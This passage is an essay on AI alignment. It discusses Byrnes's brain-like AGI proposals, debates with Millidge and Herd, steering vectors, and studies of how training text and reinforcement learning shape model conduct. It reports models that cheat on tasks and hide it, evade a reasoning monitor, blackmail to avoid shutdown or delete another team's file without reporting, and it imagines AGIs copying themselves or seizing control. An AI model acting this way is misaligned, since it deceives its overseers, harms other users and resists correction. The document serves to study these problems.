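An AGI that wanted to be helpful and accept correction might seem safer than one with its own ideas about human flourishing, but Byrnes thinks this desire would be harder to install because it concerns the AGI's own conduct. Engineers could find the concept of one person helping another by using videos, which contain plenty of examples. To find "I am being helpful", they would have to record what was active while the AGI was being sincerely helpful. But an AGI that was helping only to win their trust would behave the same way, so they might end up rewarding the thought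 of winning people's trust.

Using the concept learned from videos instead could be disastrous. If engineers want an AGI that dislikes deceiving people but edit its concept of Alice deceiving Bob, it might come to dislike deception by anyone. It could then reduce total deception by taking control of everyone who might lie, perhaps lying to them in the process. Byrnes says he would urge anyone who told him they had built such an AGI to shut it off.

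People sometimes see others do something and then want to do it themselves. In Byrnes's example, someone sees all her friends wearing green lipstick and then wants to wear it too. He hopes that research on social drives will explain how this happens. With better tools for reading the AGI's thoughts, engineers might also learn how it represents itself, and could then combine "I" with "helping".

### After the edit

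An AGI that valued nothing except human flourishing might forget to charge its battery. In principle, it could work out each time that charging would help people flourish, but a real learner can't plan everything from scratch. Byrnes thinks brains save effort by giving useful steps some of the value of their results, and that the AGI would probably have to do the same. He would let the old valences decay gradually while this process created new ones.

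The AGI would then value some subgoals in themselves. Byrnes hopes that flourishing would still outweigh them, since a step normally gets less valence than its goal. But a subgoal can outscore a plan that is only partly about flourishing. Suppose flourishing has a valence of 10, paperwork has acquired 2 and gathering computing power has acquired 6. Running the clinic is 30% flourishing and 70% paperwork, so it scores 3 + 1.4 = 4.4. Gathering computing power for its own sake scores 6. Byrnes accepts that an AGI reflecting on the meaning of life might decide to pursue its subgoals instead.

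Byrnes is less worried that the AGI would trick itself into thinking everyone was flourishing. Someone who loves the actual moon wouldn't arrange to be brainwashed into believing that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because the plan would sound terrible to them. One reader replied that people do something like this all the time, such as when they say they value peace and harmony but avoid every argument and so never settle anything. Byrnes agreed that an AGI might fail in this way too. It judges a plan by its current concept, which doesn't protect it if that concept was shallow to begin with.

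Timing is another difficulty. Engineers must wait until the AGI understands flourishing, but act before it can hide its thoughts or make backup copies of itself. Nobody knows how long that window would last, or whether it would exist. The AGI's concept of flourishing would improve as they waited, but the AGI would also become more dangerous. Byrnes suggests cutting the AGI off from the outside world, or perhaps having it only watch and predict during the first stage.

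Even a well-chosen concept could guide an AGI badly in new situations. Byrnes imagines an AGI that stops human society from ever changing, because any change would make society a worse match for the concept of "human flourishing" the AGI first learned. Or it might replace people with an endless game of The Sims if that matched the concept better than anything it could do with real people.

Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this since 2023. He now thinks "human flourishing" seems clearer to us than it is, because we use it partly as a synonym for "good". When people wonder whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they imagine it from various angles and notice how they feel. Those feelings draw on human drives, and an AGI without those drives could only judge how well the future matched its concept of flourishing.

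Readers objected that language models already judge unfamiliar moral cases well, and one guessed that Claude Opus 4's verdicts would be closer to Byrnes's than most people's. Byrnes attributes the models' good behaviour mainly to imitation. He also doubts that the test cases are really new, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He uses "new" to mean something like the modern world as an ancient Egyptian would have seen it. The distinction is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test, since any example people can write down is already a little familiar.

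An AGI could perhaps notice when a concept no longer applied clearly, for example because a plan seemed wonderful from one angle and terrible from another. It might then refuse to act. But if it refused too often, its developers would be tempted to make it less cautious until it became useful again. They could also make it want to ask people for advice, but the concept of "asking for advice" can also fail to apply clearly. The AGI would have to decide what to do if its supervisor was drunk, or if the way it phrased the question had determined the answer.

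### Do people get their values from culture?

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, is more hopeful because he thinks human values already work much like this. In his view, they are mainly abstract concepts that people absorb from language and culture by learning to predict, and reward becomes attached to them afterwards. Hunger and cold strongly direct a person who is starving or freezing, but they give a comfortable person little guidance on how to spend an afternoon. When that person asks what they should do, the answer comes largely from what their culture associates with "should".

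Millidge thinks the cortex can also send signals to the brain's reward areas, so that a concept such as justice comes to feel rewarding. Value then spreads to neighbouring concepts. If a woman supports one of a party's policies and constantly hears people mention it together with another, the second policy may start to seem good to her even if the two aren't logically connected. Propaganda exploits this, and an engineer might too, since an edit that landed slightly off target could still raise the value of the right concept.

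According to Millidge, an AGI might even have an advantage over people, because its makers wouldn't have to give it the drives that often conflict with what people say they believe. It could learn from the ideals we profess and ignore much of how we behave.

Byrnes objected to the emphasis on words. Some words have two meanings, and people can easily value one and not the other. People also struggle to put their values into words, and some have much less of an inner monologue than others. Millidge largely agreed, explaining that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts that language helps to shape.

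Byrnes and Millidge disagreed more seriously about drives. Byrnes thinks that impressing one's friends is a basic reward, just as eating when hungry is, so innate drives still give a well-fed person plenty of direction. Millidge accepted that status is directly rewarding, but thinks people pursue it through more complex values. If Byrnes is right, people learn from their culture what will impress their friends, and they care because they already want to impress them. Culture then never has to make up for missing rewards. Byrnes's moon-lover fits this account, since the new passion began with admiration for another person.

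A commenter on one of Byrnes's later essays used the history of slavery to argue for the importance of culture. For thousands of years, hardly anyone objected to slavery, even people who saw slaves suffer every day. Innate compassion evidently wasn't enough, and ideas had to spread before most people felt that slavery was wrong. Byrnes replied that successful moral movements always draw on something people already find moving, such as compassion or righteous anger.

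Both points can be true, because an idea can lead people to extend the compassion they already have to others they had excluded. The history of slavery therefore suggests that engineers who copied human drives would still need to pay attention to what the AGI read, but it doesn't show that the same books would have moved a learner with no compassion.

If engineers edited a concept's valence by hand, this dispute would matter less, because they would supply the motive themselves. They would still need to know how exact the edit had to be. Millidge describes three possibilities: an AGI with a somewhat different concept of human values might still cooperate with people, it might be safe only if its concept closely matched the human one, or any mismatch might be fatal. He thinks language models are mild evidence against the last possibility, but they aren't the kind of independent agent that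 would really test it.

### Selecting a value or rewarding it

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, groups Byrnes's plan with similar ones in *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024). He asks how you would teach an alien what "kindness" means. You could show it many examples of people helping one another, but it might think you meant something like charity, which it might find slightly contemptible. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it was thinking about kindness and tell it that this was what you meant.

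Herd argues that learning to predict produces better concepts to choose from, because the learner can compare each prediction with everything that happened, whereas a reward is only a single number. But in his story, mind-reading solves the difficult part, which is telling when the alien is thinking about kindness and when it is thinking about charity. Someone who can't tell is no better off.

A reader pointed out that a boy whose mother tells him not to hit his friends cares about the rule only because he is attached to her. Herd agreed, and said that parents can only suggest goals, while engineers could set the value of hitting directly. They would get the AGI to think about the concept, check as well as they could that it was doing so, and then strengthen the connections from that pattern of activity to the part that assigns value. He thinks they could probably make several attempts if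 the AGI were less capable than a person and kept in isolation.

*Goals selected from learned knowledge* also concedes that a concept's meaning can shift if any part of the network keeps learning. Partly for this reason, Herd favours a modest goal, such as doing what people mean and checking with them, so they can correct mistakes later. But that goal is about the AGI's own conduct, so in a brain-like AGI it would be as hard to locate as "I am being helpful".

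Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, starts from reward instead. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the AI research centre CHAI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a "friendship-shard", an influence that makes them want to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby. On this view, human values are many such influences, each active in certain situations.

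This is encouraging because the person ends up wanting to see the friend, not just to feel the reward. It also suggests that a single concept with a huge valence in every situation would be unlike any human value. Engineers who followed shard theory would try to arrange the right rewarding events, but Herd doubts that they could choose rewards that would reliably produce the value they wanted. The friend's smile must also be rewarding already, so a machine without social drives could keep telling jokes without ever forming a friendship-shard.

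### What can engineers do with today's models?

Researchers already find and adjust concepts inside language models. In one common method, they record a model's internal activity on examples that involve a concept and on similar examples that don't, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. This gives a list of numbers, called a vector. Adding the vector to the model's activity as it generates text pushes the output towards the concept, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

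*How's it going?* applies this idea to reward. The researchers built a maze out of emoji with no obvious emotional associations and trained models on it. A ruler brought reward, a card index brought punishment, and a receipt brought neither. Once the models were good at the maze, the researchers extracted one vector for rewarded choices and another for punished ones. Researchers can therefore look for traces of reward inside a model without relying on words like "good" and "bad". But reward in a maze is much simpler to locate than the concept of human flourishing.

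Steering is also imprecise. A reader of Herd's essay estimated in 2024 that such methods usually worked about 70% of the time on behaviour unlike the examples used to develop them. At that rate, an AGI facing ten independent, unfamiliar decisions would get all ten right only about 3% of the time. Methods have improved since then, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits some of the improvement to causal abstraction, which tests an explanation of a model by changing the model's internal parts and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

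Language models don't have a separate component that scores every plan, so engineers steer one by nudging whatever it is currently producing. A brain-like AGI would have such a component, which engineers could in principle edit once instead of nudging the AGI continually. Attaching motivation to a concept should therefore be easier than it is with today's models, provided that the engineers have found the right concept.

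Keeping track of the concept would be harder, because the AGI would keep learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a coding assistant whose developers train, freeze and test it before release. If it learned from its users after release, it could drift away from the version that passed the tests. Even during ordinary training, developers can't steer what a model learns, according to Goodfire's *Intentional design*. They train it, test it, change the set-up and try again. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, hopes to replace this process with continuous measurement and correction.

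In the 2026 *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes warned against relying on interpretability. Some of what an AGI knows may be hard to describe, like the thousands of small tricks that a charming salesperson uses without being able to explain them. Even if engineers could understand any one entry in its world model, they would have millions to check, and would have to keep checking as the entries changed. A less careful competitor could get ahead by not stopping to check. An AGI running at 1,000 times human speed would gain nearly six weeks of new experience during a one-hour inspection if engineers left it running.

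Engineers would also have to decide whether to keep correcting the AGI's values as its concepts changed. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes explains that continued learning from reward tends to make an AGI exploit any flaw in its reward function. An AGI rewarded for human approval might kidnap people's families to get that approval. Relabelling the concept from time to time would help only if the AGI hadn't learned to influence the people doing the labelling.

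Engineers could instead let the reward function keep reading the AGI's thoughts. Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way when we learn that a distant friend is suffering. Many safety researchers consider this dangerous in language models, because penalising a model whenever a detector finds a deceptive thought may teach it to have deceptive thoughts that the detector misses. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would be less vulnerable. Reward would change its desires, but only prediction errors would change its beliefs, so a penalty couldn't directly reshape its concept of deception into one the detector would miss.

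He later added a correction. Suppose engineers give the selfish planner a detector that subtracts 6 whenever the planner thinks "I am cheating these people". Queuing scores 5 and pushing in scores 8 − 6 = 2, so it queues. One day it happens to think of pushing in as "joining the man I was chatting to". The detector doesn't fire, so the plan scores 8 and the planner pushes in. It came to this way of thinking by chance, not because of the penalty, but the reward that follows will make it think that way more often.

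## If reading and upbringing worked, what advantage would language models keep?

A language model in the planner's place would probably have queued without a detector, because people in its training text mostly wait their turn. Even if a brain-like AGI learned the same concepts and norms from the same text, the two systems would still differ in how norms come to govern their behavior. The language model starts with humanlike conduct, whereas the brain-like AGI has to learn its conduct from reward. If this difference matters, language models have an advantage that a brain-like AGI could not get from reading.

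| | Language model | Brain-like AGI that has read the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Human concepts | Learns them by predicting text | Learns them by predicting text, video and its own experience |
| Knowledge of norms | Good | Probably as good |
| Conduct before any reward training | Mostly humanlike | None |
| Order of arrival | Skill and decent conduct come together | Skill at getting reward may come first |
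| Inspection before release | Developers can test a frozen copy | The system keeps changing after the test |

The language model would have no lasting lead in concepts or knowledge of norms. The brain-like AGI might do better, since it could test a norm by breaking it, for example by facing the wrong way in a lift and seeing how the other passengers react.

The order in which a system learns skills and norms is more important. A story about a doctor shows a language model both how to diagnose an illness and how to break the news kindly, and the model learns to predict both. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI that wants approval to discover flattery before it learns to be honest, so there may be a period when it is good at getting its way but has no scruples.

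Developers also have less to lose by limiting reward learning in a language model than in a brain-like AGI. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, developers who push a language model too hard towards high ratings end up with nonsense, perhaps the word "bean" over and over, so they have a selfish reason to stop while the model is still close to human text. A brain-like AGI gets its competence from reward, so developers who held back its reward learning would get a system that couldn't do much.

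Language models would be easier to inspect because developers freeze them before release. Suppose a brain-like AGI has spent six months building up a company, and a weaker but trusted AI checks one in a thousand of its decisions. Byrnes doubts this would work, because each decision depends on six months of learning that the checker doesn't have. Language models would lose much of this advantage if they also started learning on the job.

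### Does imitated conduct count as motivation?

A language model has no separate component that scores its thoughts, so we can't look directly for an aversion to breaking a norm. But we can test whether it still behaves well when circumstances change. It might be honest only in one role, just as an actor who plays an honest man may cheat at cards after the show.

There is some evidence that when developers attach good conduct to a character, the model does not always play that character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After further training, models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think".

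This doesn't make the conduct fake. If a model played an honest character in every situation it met, its users would have little reason to care whether anything lay behind the role. Human honesty also varies with the role, as when a scrupulous accountant bluffs at poker. Safety depends on how easily something, most likely later training, can move the model out of the role.

### Does the effect of reading survive later training?

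Researchers can test this by changing what a model reads and then training it further. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment using documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat on tasks without giving examples. The model then cheated more or less, depending on the documents. So a language model can pick up conduct from a description, whereas Byrnes's observer never picks it up by watching Ahmed queue.

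In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues built four models from scratch, each on about 550 billion word fragments. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of written scenarios, such as whether to make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

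| What the model read | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models were then trained on the same example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had been trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and the later training did not include reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

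OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) added that missing stage. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs. They trained a second copy on the documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, with no safety training. On the written scenarios, the three still differed in the expected order, though by less. In realistic conversations, the copies trained on documents about good and bad AIs mostly behaved alike. On tasks where a model could cheat or secretly break rules, the three did not differ significantly on average.

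Kutasov and colleagues got a more lasting effect. They trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. In a test where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't work against the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

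They also found that training worked better when the examples included reasons. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when later training conflicts with earlier training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They first trained a model on documents, totaling 190 million word fragments, about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work out fairly. They then trained it on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so a motive to be fair or a motive to save money would explain the right answer. When the researchers made the two motives conflict, the model chose the fair crew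 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated this, changing only 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) so that the right answer was a cheaper crew that the charter would have passed over. The model then chose the fair crew 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

The researchers also varied how much the fair crew cost, which comes close to testing motivation. The first model kept choosing the fair crew as it became more expensive, while the second soon stopped, much like the selfish planner that queues only when it benefits from doing so. Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect even without conflicting examples. In another model, reading about the charter made a difference of 34% after training on worked examples, but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.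 When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew.

These results fit together fairly well. What a model has read affects its conduct where later training leaves the matter open, but loses much of its influence where later training favours something else. However, Baines and colleagues' charter was supported only by a relatively small set of invented documents, while ordinary honesty has support throughout human writing. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and others that behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust than behaviour learned in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. Ordinary honesty may therefore be much harder to train away than the charter was. Baines and colleagues also used only a few kinds of model, ran most conditions once, and expect that leading companies have better methods.

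### What does reinforcement learning do to conduct?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretraining leaves a model with 100 patterns of behaviour, of which 50 are decent in all circumstances, 5 are decent until betrayal would benefit the model, and 45 are rude or incoherent. Training on feedback removes the 45, because raters can see what is wrong with them. Raters can't tell the 5 from the 50, so both groups remain, and the decent patterns still outnumber the treacherous ones by ten to one. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will gradually erode this good conduct, which came from human text.

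Then the model trains on tasks that a program grades, and cheating sometimes fools the program. If each round multiplies the strength of the treacherous patterns relative to the decent ones by 1.5, the treacherous patterns will be stronger after six rounds. If nothing could fool the program, the factor might be close to 1, and the ratio would hardly change. Byrnes doesn't know whether developers can get the factor all the way down to 1.

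There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much of a leading model's training is now reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues, citing work from 2025, say that pretraining typically accounts for most of the computing, and the share of reinforcement learning has been growing. Computing is a poor measure of influence, though. Byrnes points out that much of the computing in reinforcement learning is used to generate attempts rather than to change the model, but 164 examples were enough to reverse the behavior of Baines and colleagues' model. Which conduct gets rewarded probably matters more than how much computing reinforcement learning uses.

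Some evidence goes against Byrnes. In OpenAI's experiment, the models' conduct in conversation improved on every test except blackmail while they trained on mathematics and programming, with no training on safety. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models' conduct also improved in situations outside the training, and the improvement held up when people tried to undermine it. So reinforcement learning doesn't always erode good conduct, and can strengthen it when developers reward beneficial traits.

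Leading models do cheat, though. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

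OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. All three learned from a great deal of human text, so human text alone evidently doesn't determine how often a model cheats. We can't tell from these scores how much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, pretraining and safety training.

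The scores are even weaker evidence about motives. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is a reasonable conclusion to draw from a high score. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may care about the other team's files or may have learned that tests of this kind punish cheating. The tests could also miss rare misconduct. A model that cheats once in 1,000 runs has an 88% chance of not cheating in 125 runs.

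A model's written reasoning may not reveal its motives. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from the accompanying safety report. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words to do with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention that it was cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair guide to how much it cheated, the number of these unmentioned cases roughly quadrupled.

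In a similar run without this penalty, talk of cheating stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. It shows that reasoning can stop being good evidence of a model's motives once training penalises what the reasoning contains. The model need not have wanted to deceive anyone, because a penalty on certain words can make them rarer by itself, much as the selfish planner escaped its detector by chance.

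### Putting a language model inside an agent

A future AGI might combine the two designs. Millidge expects a language model to be the main part of its world model, perhaps alongside other networks for vision, with reinforcement learning applied to the whole system or to a layer around it. Language models already exist and work very well, so he thinks almost any AGI design will use them. Byrnes expects language models to reach a limit and researchers to turn to systems built around reinforcement learning. He told Millidge that if he shared Millidge's expectations, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus and work on something else.

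How much good conduct such a hybrid inherited would depend on how it used the language model. Suppose the selfish planner uses one only to predict people. The model predicts that pushing into the queue will lead to some grumbling and a 10% chance of a ban. Pushing in still scores 8 against 5 for queuing, so the planner pushes in. The same model might have queued politely if it had been generating the planner's next move. Its predictions give the planner a great deal of knowledge about people without making it any more polite, and could also help it pick the excuse people were most likely to believe.

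If the language model also proposes actions, the planner can inherit its manners as well as its knowledge. Suppose 99% of the proposals are to queue and 1% are to push in. A planner that acts on the first proposal will push in 1% of the time. But a planner that samples several proposals and picks the highest-scoring one will push in whenever that option appears, if pushing in scores higher than queuing.

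| Proposals considered | Chance that the planner pushes in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

A better-behaved language model would help. If only one in a million of its proposals involved pushing in, the planner would need about 700,000 proposals to have an even chance of seeing one that did. Developers could also limit the number of proposals, but a planner is capable partly because it considers many options, so the limit would make it somewhat less capable. And if they trained the language model on whichever proposals scored best, it would start to propose pushing in more often. The hybrid would then have the same problem as a language model trained on tasks that reward cheating.

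Byrnes thinks continued learning would eventually remove the inherited conduct. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and leaving them for the equivalent of thousands of years to invent new sciences. He doubts that they could do it, but his argument about conduct doesn't depend on that doubt. The models would have to keep absorbing their own discoveries, and Byrnes argues that some measure of what works would have to determine which ideas they kept, or errors would pile up. Over the centuries, that measure would shape the models more and human text would shape them less. If each century added as much training as the models had at the start, the original training would make up a tenth of the total after nine centuries.

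One reader replied that developers could keep adding training in good character, for example as 10% of everything new, so that its share never fell below 10% in the long run. The reader also pointed out that people interpret new experiences in the light of values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and language models might do the same. This is plausible, but a fixed share may not be enough. Baines and colleagues tried a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. Models became less attached to whichever of the two they had read about.

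A brain-like AGI with suitable social drives could have the advantage here, because its reward function would make disapproval just as unpleasant after centuries as at the start. A language model learns its norms from text in training, and unless developers keep rewarding it for following them, its later experience may not reinforce them.
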